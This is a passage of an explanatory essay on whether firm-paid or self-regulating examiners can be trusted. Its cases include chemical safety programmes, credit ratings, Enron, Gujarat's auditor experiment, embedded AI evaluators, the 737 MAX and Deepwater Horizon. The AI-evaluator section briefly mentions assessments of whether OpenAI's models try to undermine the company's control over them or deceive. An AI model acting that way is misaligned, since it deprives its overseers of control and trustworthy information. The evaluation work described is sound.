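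Membership could raise pollution if it protects a company from criticism. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major crisis, and less once the industry had set up its programme, Responsible Care. The programme seems to have protected its members' reputations, as they had hoped. But a company that suffers less from its rivals' accidents also has less reason to make those rivals behave responsibly.

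### Fewer accidents at members' plants

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a better result for safety. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* combined pollution data with OSHA's records of accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. The data covered 2,963 plants and 304 such accidents from 1988 to 2001.

Members' plants averaged 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants, but members also tended to run more hazardous plants. To correct for this, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the share of a company's toxic emissions that federal air pollution rules already required it to control. A company with a high share could join cheaply because it had to cut those emissions anyway, and the equipment for cleaning exhaust gases does little to prevent explosions or falls.

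After this correction, membership appeared to reduce accidents by 69%. The table gives the estimated yearly chance of an accident at a member's plant.

| Type of accident | Without the programme | With the programme | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 4.31% | 1.32% | −2.99 |
| Accidents involving chemical processes or violations related to the codes | 6.70% | 0.95% | −5.75 |
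| Fatal accidents | 1.10% | 0.50% | −0.60 (not significant) |

These numbers can't all be right, because the accidents in the second row are a subset of those in the first and so can't be more common. The estimates for all accidents and for the subset were also significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%. When the researchers instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, they found 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, which would be a cut of roughly 30% compared with the rate members actually had. Responsible Care probably prevented some accidents, but 69% is not a reliable estimate of the reduction.

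A programme could plausibly reduce accidents without reducing pollution. An accident damages the company's own plant, injures its staff and raises its insurance costs. Workers want to avoid accidents too, so a chief executive who starts asking about safety will find plenty of support from them. Cutting emissions often requires expensive new equipment, and a company gains little from reducing a pollutant that the law doesn't restrict. On this explanation, Responsible Care helped managers notice precautions that were already in their company's interest but did not make them pay for benefits that went mostly to other people, which is what the externality argument predicts.

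### Did outside auditors help?

If self-assessment was to blame for the programme's poor results, as critics had argued, compulsory certification should have improved them. Vidovic and colleagues compared members' plants with other chemical plants from 1995 to 2010, before and after certification began. Emissions fell in both groups, but certification made no statistically significant difference to how fast they fell at members' plants, which remained dirtier than the others.

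Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied accidents at 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and also found no significant effect from certification. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, but that explanation works less well for emissions, which plants report every year.

The auditors certified that a company had a system for setting goals and checking its progress, but they did not require its emissions to reach any particular level. Such certification may still help in other settings. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies in which plants certified under ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard, cut pollution more than others did, although another study found no such link.

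Andrew King, who wrote the 2000 study with Lenox, argues in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. Responsible Care added the checks, but members that performed badly still faced little risk of being punished by their association.

### When firms keep a promise to police themselves

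Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to learn which companies follow through on commitments to police themselves. Some of the plants had made this commitment under an Environmental Protection Agency policy that reduces penalties for companies that find and report their own violations and take steps to prevent more.

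Plants were more likely to keep the commitment if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, but less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. A plant that promises reform while facing a penalty may only want to avoid the penalty, whereas one that expects regular inspections has a continuing reason to do what it promised and knows that its competitors can't easily save money by cheating.

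Plants with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through on their commitments. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a companion study by Toffel and Short, found that plants that committed to police themselves later had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution, but the evidence was strong only for plants with clean records. A voluntary commitment therefore helps a regulator identify firms it can probably trust, but does much less to reform firms with poor records.

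Regulators also reduced their scrutiny of plants that had made the commitment. This leaves inspectors more time for worse plants, but if regulators reduce scrutiny too far, they will remove the surveillance that helped make the commitments credible.

### Inspections assigned by lottery

Short and Toffel could not rule out every difference between plants that regulators watched closely and plants that they didn't. Inspectors tend to visit dangerous workplaces, often after an unusually bad year, which distorts ordinary comparisons. California's workplace safety agency avoided this problem from 1996 to 2006 by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random.

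Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 workplaces that the agency had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar ones it had not chosen. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the firms' own safety logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which makes injuries seem to rise. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The estimates are imprecise, and the true reduction in injuries could have been as small as 2%. The improvement appeared to last at least five years.

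The researchers also looked for the damage that opponents of OSHA expected. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their best estimate was that inspections increased employment by 2.7%, and the 95% confidence interval excluded a fall of more than 0.5%. Their estimate for sales was less precise, and sales might have fallen by as much as 8.4%.

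Levine estimated that each inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years, before counting what firms spent to comply. He relied on an insurer's rough figures for costs such as lost production. But if his estimate is even roughly right, many firms had overlooked precautions that would have saved them money. Managers' inattention can therefore justify inspections even when most of the loss falls on the firm.

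The study is weaker than its title suggests because the researchers did not have the list from which California drew workplaces by lottery, so they had to find comparison firms themselves. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the chosen workplaces they visited. The US Department of Labor therefore rated the study's evidence as moderate.

A larger federal study avoided much of this problem. OSHA had a list of workplaces with high injury rates but too few inspectors to visit them all, so it chose among them at random. About 29,000 workplaces were eligible, according to the study plan, *A Low-Cost RCT of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* (2014). In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) found that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, again a 9% fall. They calculated that OSHA could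 have prevented up to twice as many by choosing the workplaces where inspections would reduce injuries most.

There is thus better evidence that government inspections reduce injuries than that voluntary programmes reduce pollution or accidents, but the two sets of studies measured different things. Chemical companies outside Responsible Care had to obey the same laws as its members, so the research on the programme measured what it added to regulation, not how well it would work alone. The lotteries tested the effect of visits from an inspector with legal powers, but not whether the inspector has to work for the government. An industry body that, like INPO, inspects thoroughly and is backed by a regulator might achieve something similar.

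### From injuries to catastrophes

None of these studies measured the chance of a disaster like Bhopal. Elliott (2007) warns against confusing a safety system's effect on everyday injuries with any effect it has on catastrophic failures.

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. A panel led by the former secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had taken a falling rate of personal injuries at its American refineries as a sign that their chemical processes were safe. Measures that reduce personal injuries, such as guard rails and protective gloves, don't stop a tower from overfilling with flammable liquid.

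Larger samples would help only a little. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had 23,780 yearly observations of plants, but even fatal accidents were too rare to give a clear result. If the chance of a Bhopal-scale disaster were one in 100,000 per plant per year, a sample of that size would have about a 20% chance of including one. Researchers could instead study warning signs of a major accident, such as chemical leaks, failed safety valves and overdue repairs. But companies inside and outside the programmes would have to report these events, as chemical companies must already do with toxic emissions.

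## Can an examiner paid by the examined firm be trusted?

The auditors who certified Responsible Care's members and the assessors who passed Heartland and Target all worked for the companies they examined. Governments often accept this arrangement because private examiners have skills and staff that agencies lack, and because the firm pays for the examination. But a firm that hires its own examiner can replace one who is too strict.

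An examiner can profit from a false report even if exposure would damage its reputation. Defenders of client-paid examiners argue that nobody will pay for an examiner's approval once it has sold a few false reports. But suppose an auditor makes a profit of $50,000 a year from a client and expects to keep that client for five years. An honest but unfavorable report that loses the client costs the auditor $250,000. A false clean report has a 2% chance of being exposed, which would cost the auditor $2 million in fines and lost business, or $40,000 on average. The auditor does better by lying unless the chance of exposure is above 12.5%. If somebody else chooses the auditor, an honest report loses it no business, so even a 2% chance of exposure makes lying unprofitable.

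### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Until about 1970, the main American agencies sold their ratings to investors. They then began charging the companies whose bonds they rated, partly because photocopiers let investors share ratings that only one of them had bought.

The two largest agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers at different times, so the effect of the change can be tested. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While Moody's charged issuers and Standard & Poor's still charged investors, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's, but only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such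 as those that brought in larger fees.

The same conflict became far more expensive when banks began packaging mortgages. A bank pooled thousands of loans and sold the right to the payments in slices. The top slice got paid first, so it lost money only after the lower slices had lost everything. The bank earned more if an agency rated a larger slice triple-A, and if it disliked one agency's answer, it could try another. Moody's revenue from rating such products grew from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006, according to the *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011).

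In 2006 Moody's gave about 30 mortgage securities a triple-A rating every working day. The commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of those securities. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2011 that the agencies had downgraded to junk more than 90% of the triple-A subprime mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007.

However, a downgraded security does not always lose money. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig (2018) tracked the payments on these securities in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* and found that those rated triple-A had lost only 2.3% on average by the end of 2013. Losses were much larger on collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which banks made by repackaging the riskier slices and which agencies also rated largely triple-A. In *Collateral Damage* (2011), Larry Cordell, Yilin Huang and Meredith Williams estimated that these CDOs would lose 65%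 of their original value.

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* by John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang (2012) examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often allowed a larger triple-A slice than its own model supported. The adjustments were largest where the model had produced the least favourable results, and the CDOs that received them later suffered worse downgrades. Bad data can't explain these adjustments, so they count against the agencies' best defence, which is that they made an honest mistake because their models, like the banks' own, relied on data from good years.

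More competition among rating agencies seems to have made the problem worse. As a third agency, Fitch, won business, the ratings that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave to companies rose and became worse at predicting default, according to Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn's *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011). This makes sense if the customer is the issuer, who wants a high rating more than an accurate one.

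In May 2010 the Senate voted for Senator Al Franken's proposal to have a public board choose the rating agency for each new security of this kind. Congress weakened the proposal in the final Dodd-Frank Act. The SEC studied the idea but never adopted it, and issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate their securities.

### Enron and the overseer of auditors

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated several years of profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work.

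Enron's fees were only about half of one per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm had good reason to protect its reputation. The partners who handled Enron had much more to lose from a quarrel with the client, and they had offices in Enron's building. Carl Bass, a member of the group that reviewed Andersen's difficult accounting decisions, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained, and Andersen removed him from the account.

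When Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, auditors regulated themselves, and the large firms reviewed one another. A month later, Enron's auditor, Andersen, announced that a review by Deloitte had found its quality controls satisfactory. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents about Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and almost all of its staff.

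The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 replaced self-policing with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years, and a levy on listed companies pays for most of its work. The audited company still pays its auditor, but under the act independent directors rather than managers choose the auditor, the lead partner must step aside after five years, and the auditor can't sell the company many kinds of consulting.

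Researchers have found some benefits from inspecting auditors. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign companies listed in the United States. Some countries, including China, kept the board's inspectors out. Auditors whom the board could inspect warned more often that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found a related effect in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020) by comparing auditors that became subject to inspection at different times. Investors reacted more strongly to a company's profit figures once its auditor was subject to inspection, which suggests that they trusted the figures more.

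More than 600 small audit firms left the market after the act, and Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox showed in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011) that the firms that left tended to be the worse ones. The remaining firms still do flawed work. In 2023 the board's inspectors judged that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 46% of the audits examined, although the inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits.

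### The experiment in Gujarat

Studies of Enron and the rating agencies can't separate the effect of who pays the examiner from other factors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment that came much closer.

The Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, and for 2009 and 2010 they put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

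- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A common pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, set high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
- Engineers from technical colleges returned to a random fifth of the measured sites and took the readings again.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

The other factories carried on as before, and engineers checked some of their readings too. Their auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from chimneys, but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, which suited their clients. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of these auditors' readings wrongly showed that a factory was within the legal limit.

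The new rules cut such false readings by about 80%. Some auditors worked for factories in both groups at the same time. They reported truthfully under the new rules but kept filing false reports under the old ones, so the difference came from the rules rather than from better auditors.

Factories responded by polluting less. In a separate survey at the end of the experiment, emissions at factories under the new rules were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, enough to move a factory from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which risked the most from an honest report because the regulator could shut them down or cut off their electricity and water. If the regulator had lacked that power, the auditors might have become just as honest without reducing pollution.

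The researchers made all the changes at once, so nobody knows how much random assignment would achieve without the re-checks, or the re-checks without the fixed fee. Chimney smoke is also unusually easy to measure twice. Still, this is the best evidence on the question. In 2015, Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state.

### Examiners who work inside banks

At the largest American banks, public examiners work on site all year. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gets nearly all of its money from fees those banks pay. In that sense a bank pays its examiner, as Enron paid its auditor. But a bank can't pick its examiners, negotiate the fee or send the examiners home. The law lets them see any of the bank's records. It also bars them from most borrowing from a bank they examine, and makes senior examiners wait a year before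 taking a job there.

Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser measured the effects of closer examination in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020). Each regional branch of the Federal Reserve spends extra time on the largest banks in its district, so a bank may get more attention than an equally large bank elsewhere. Banks that got more attention had less risky loans and steadier results, and grew just as fast. The three economists worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which does such examinations, but their study is well designed.

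Stationing examiners at a bank doesn't ensure that they catch problems or get them fixed in time. In 2012 traders in JPMorgan Chase's London office lost about $6.2 billion on derivatives while the OCC had some 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate subcommittee found that JPMorgan had left the portfolio's results out of several routine reports and that the OCC hadn't noticed the omission. Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank found the bank's problems but were too slow to make it fix them.

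### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. The company put this into practice the next month with METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models. Anthropic, like its critics, had a reason to want this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. An evaluator can examine the secret evidence and publish a conclusion.

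Six METR employees now have desks and computers at Anthropic and can use roughly the same internal tools as its risk assessment staff, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine its control over them. A team from the nonprofit Transluce will spend six weeks on site checking whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of one type of training. Goodfire analyses what happens inside a model as it works.

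| | Resident bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | A public agency | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays | Banks, through compulsory fees | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies workspace and free use of its models | OpenAI supplies Apollo with tools and computing power |
| What they can see | Any record, by law | About what Anthropic's own risk staff see | What OpenAI agrees each assessment needs |
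| Who can redact or delay a report | The agency, which keeps most findings secret | Anthropic can redact certain kinds of information | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Who can make the firm act | The agency | Nobody outside Anthropic | Nobody outside OpenAI |

Publishing gives AI evaluators one clear advantage over bank examiners. Their freedom to publish has grown, at least on paper. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of a report for METR under older terms. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review under those terms, though Anthropic made no redactions. Under the October terms, Anthropic has no veto, but it can still remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what belongs in them.

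METR's next report, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, strained the arrangement much more. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

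The findings METR did publish were awkward for Anthropic. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company was less sure in the confidential version of the same document, where it called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which had read both versions, suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. An outsider without access to the confidential version couldn't have made that correction. But readers mostly have to take METR's word for its own estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before.

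Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells its team unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, though Apollo can report a refusal to confirm. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that access limited to agreed topics falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

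### Are these evaluators independent?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to recuse itself, that METR is too small, and that Anthropic can end any authority METR has over it at any time.

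Financial dependence is the weakest argument against trusting METR. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, only free use of the company's models. In August METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic's fees the way Andersen's Houston partners depended on Enron's. METR's willingness to correct Anthropic's public figure is also some evidence that it can be trusted.

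Gyges has a stronger case about size and authority. The November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, a small fraction of what the OCC had at JPMorgan. Anthropic can also turn an examiner away, which no bank can do to the OCC. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company declined to let the UK government's AI Security Institute test its Claude Mythos 5.1 model before release.

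Other developers may choose much friendlier examiners than METR. The companies that signed the White House accord promised to use independent auditors or evaluators, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could keep the promise by hiring a demanding evaluator or by giving a narrow question to the firm that helped design its safeguards. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and outside review of the assessors' own work. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments of AI systems and would gain customers from such rules, but her description of the gap is accurate.

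Developers and evaluators have proposed or adopted some safeguards of their own. Anthropic's policy is that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for disclosing conflicts of interest, for waiting periods and for disputes. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* notes that evaluators have proposed their own minimum conditions, which cover access to models, pay that depends on the result, and when to step aside. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims, which would make it harder to use a vague question to avoid a clear answer. All of these are voluntary, and a company that signed the accord can ignore the ones it didn't write.

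There is also a case against formally accrediting evaluators too soon. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says that evaluators need expertise suited to the system they are examining, and that their methods still differ too much to compare their results. An accredited firm that follows a fixed checklist might satisfy Desai's rules but still miss the danger, as Heartland's accredited assessors did.

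### What made examiners honest

The Gujarat auditors became honest when the factory could no longer choose them and somebody might repeat their work. The source of the money seems to matter less than the firm's control over it. Banks fund the OCC, and factories could just as well have funded Gujarat's common pool, as long as no single firm could reward or punish its own examiner. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, companies still pay their auditors directly, and the benefits researchers have since found come mostly from inspections of the auditors.

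Those inspections have to be a surprise. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the audit firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the oversight board planned to inspect and improved some of the files before the inspectors arrived. Some of the lists came from people KPMG had hired from the board. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019, partly for this.

Applying this to AI would be difficult but possible. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the evaluators and send a second team to repeat a random sample of their tests. Repeating a test may require access to the model, as Solaiman points out, so the second team would need the same clearance as the first. Qualified evaluators are also few, and METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded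 evaluators, including who should fund them.

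## Do public regulators stay informed and independent?

Assigning examiners through a public body helps only if that body understands what they report and will act on it. Critics of public regulation doubt both, arguing that agencies tend to fall behind the technology, take orders from politicians or become captured by the industry they oversee. If they are right, government approval is less reliable than it seems, and passengers and customers who trust it may be less careful than they would be without it.

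### Stigler's theory of regulation

The economist George Stigler made the classic argument in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Readers have associated him with the idea of "regulatory capture" ever since, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in the article.

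Stigler started from the fact that a government, unlike a firm, can force people to do things. An industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. He thought an industry would usually rather keep competitors out than receive cash, because cash would attract newcomers who would take a share. His example was the American limit on oil imports, which cost the country at least $5 billion a year. Refiners would have done as well from a direct payment of $2.5 billion, but they would have had to share it with every new refinery.

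Voters put up with this because each of them loses little. The $5 billion came to about $25 for each of roughly 200 million Americans, too little to make it worth studying oil policy. The refiners gained enough to reward politicians who helped them and to campaign against those who didn't. Voters also choose a single representative to handle all issues, so a politician rarely loses an election over one industry's privileges.

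Stigler's evidence came mostly from rules about prices and competition. The board that regulated airline routes had admitted no new major airlines since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate truckers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to under 16,000 in 1959, while the freight they carried grew enormously.

Stigler's study of truck weight limits is closer to safety regulation. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more. A heavy truck does the same damage to a road either way, but only a truck that runs between stations competes with the railway. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks and where railways carried freight over longer distances, which made trucks less of a threat to them. Limits were also looser where the roads were better,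 so the public interest seems to have mattered too. He admitted that his other statistical test, on occupational licensing, gave weak results.

A reassessment in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness, and later events support that criticism. Congress opened airlines to competition in 1978 and trucking in 1980, the latter over the objections of many trucking companies. Sam Peltzman, who estimated the cost of the 1962 drug law, defends a milder version of the theory, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He accepts that a rule can improve safety and still favour large firms, which can more easily afford to prove that a drug works or to comply with the Dodd-Frank Act.

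Stigler's reasoning predicts that a safety agency will be lenient on technical details, such as flight-control software, that matter a great deal to a large company and that the public can't follow.

### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

Boeing was under heavy financial pressure to compete with a new Airbus jet when it designed the 737 MAX, and it had the aircraft certified as a new version of a 1967 model. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which affected its stability in some conditions. Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors measuring its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

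The FAA let Boeing employees do most of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing's certification unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw them had 47 (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). The FAA at first kept the right to review MCAS, but handed final approval to Boeing late in the process (Insurance Journal, 2020). By 2016, Boeing employees were responsible for 87% of the certification, including the plans that covered MCAS (Fierce Sensors, *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*).

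The FAA also relied on Boeing to tell it which changes from earlier models were significant, and Boeing did not list MCAS. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff published in 2020, traces what the agency missed:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.
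- In 2013 Boeing staff decided not to present MCAS as a new function, because doing so could mean more certification work and more pilot training. One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed.
- In 2016 another representative asked colleagues what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received faulty sensor data. He did not pass his concerns to the FAA.

Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds. The FAA's test pilots knew about the change, but Gates reports that Boeing played it down in briefings and that key officials did not understand it. Boeing had no legal duty to share some of the information it withheld, such as the ten-second result.

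On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what was wrong and told the crew to cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft and countered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines MAX six minutes after takeoff, killing 157.

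After the first MAX crash, the FAA knew that more could follow. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. It began asking detailed questions about MCAS in January, and its managers were still reviewing the resulting report when the second aircraft crashed. It grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

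### Was the FAA captured?

The House committee's staff blamed regulatory capture. The approval of MCAS is weak evidence for that, since officials who didn't understand the danger can't have ignored it to please Boeing. The committee had better evidence from other disputes, including one over lightning protection on the 787, in which FAA managers overruled specialists who had judged a Boeing design unsafe or against the rules. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49% of respondents believed that the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34% named fear of retribution as a reason not to report them.

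This criticism came from both parties. The Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

The DOT Office of Inspector General, the transportation department's internal watchdog, put more weight on the FAA's lack of knowledge. It found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that this process had left the agency with a serious misunderstanding of MCAS. FAA guidance did not adequately address new technology in old models, which supports critics who say regulators fall behind. The watchdog also found that Boeing's structure did not give enough independence to the employees who acted for the FAA. In Boeing's own 2016 survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

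### What the FAA has taken back and returned

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems. The FAA can still delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees, but the Act gives it a say over which employees do that work and forbids their supervisors to interfere.

The FAA also took back from Boeing the narrower task of issuing airworthiness certificates for finished aircraft, for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. That did not prevent poor work in the factory. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. That October, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that those processes were not effective.

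From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA took turns issuing certificates for some aircraft, alternating each week (FAA, 2025). The FAA (2026) reported that after eight months the quality findings were similar in both sets of weeks, and that Boeing resumed issuing all the certificates for both models on 20 July 2026. The comparison is reassuring about Boeing's final inspections, but Boeing knew the FAA was watching, and the test did not cover design approval, where MCAS had gone wrong.

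The FAA has become more cautious about approving aircraft designs. In August 2026 it approved the smaller MAX-7 after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) states that its staff did or directly reviewed significant parts of the work on flight controls and safety assessments, and that it required changes to the flight-control software and pilot alerts.

### Deepwater Horizon

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore drilling, had conflicting legal duties. It sold companies the right to drill in federal waters, collected royalties on what they produced and policed their safety. In 2008 it took in more than $20 billion, which gave politicians of both parties a reason to want more drilling.

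In 1991, three years after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in the North Sea, the MMS considered requiring companies to adopt a safety management system. The industry asked to do this voluntarily, and the American Petroleum Institute, its trade association, published a recommended practice in 1993. The MMS relied on it for the next 17 years. In 2009 the agency proposed making parts of the practice compulsory, but companies objected, and the rule was still unfinished when the Deepwater Horizon exploded on 20 April 2010. The explosion killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days.

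Shortly before the explosion, the crew misread a pressure test that should have warned them the well was not sealed. No MMS rule required the test or explained how to interpret it. The agency had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, and drilling had moved into much deeper water than its rules were written for. Some of its staff were also too close to the companies. One inspector examined a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job there.

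Britain had responded to Piper Alpha by moving responsibility for offshore safety out of the department that promoted oil production. The National Commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon found that from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones. Many of the same companies operated in both, so differences between companies probably don't explain much of the gap, though differences in the work or in how countries count deaths may explain some of it.

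The United States made the offshore drilling industry's recommended safety practice compulsory in October 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon spill. It moved royalty collection to a separate office that month, and a year later it split leasing and safety between two new bureaus. A 2013 rule added outside audits, but drilling companies pay the auditors, who are accredited by a body that the industry founded after the spill. The split removed a motive for leniency but did not make the new safety bureau competent. In 2016 GAO found that the bureau was still using investigation procedures from before the spill.

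### The near misses over Washington

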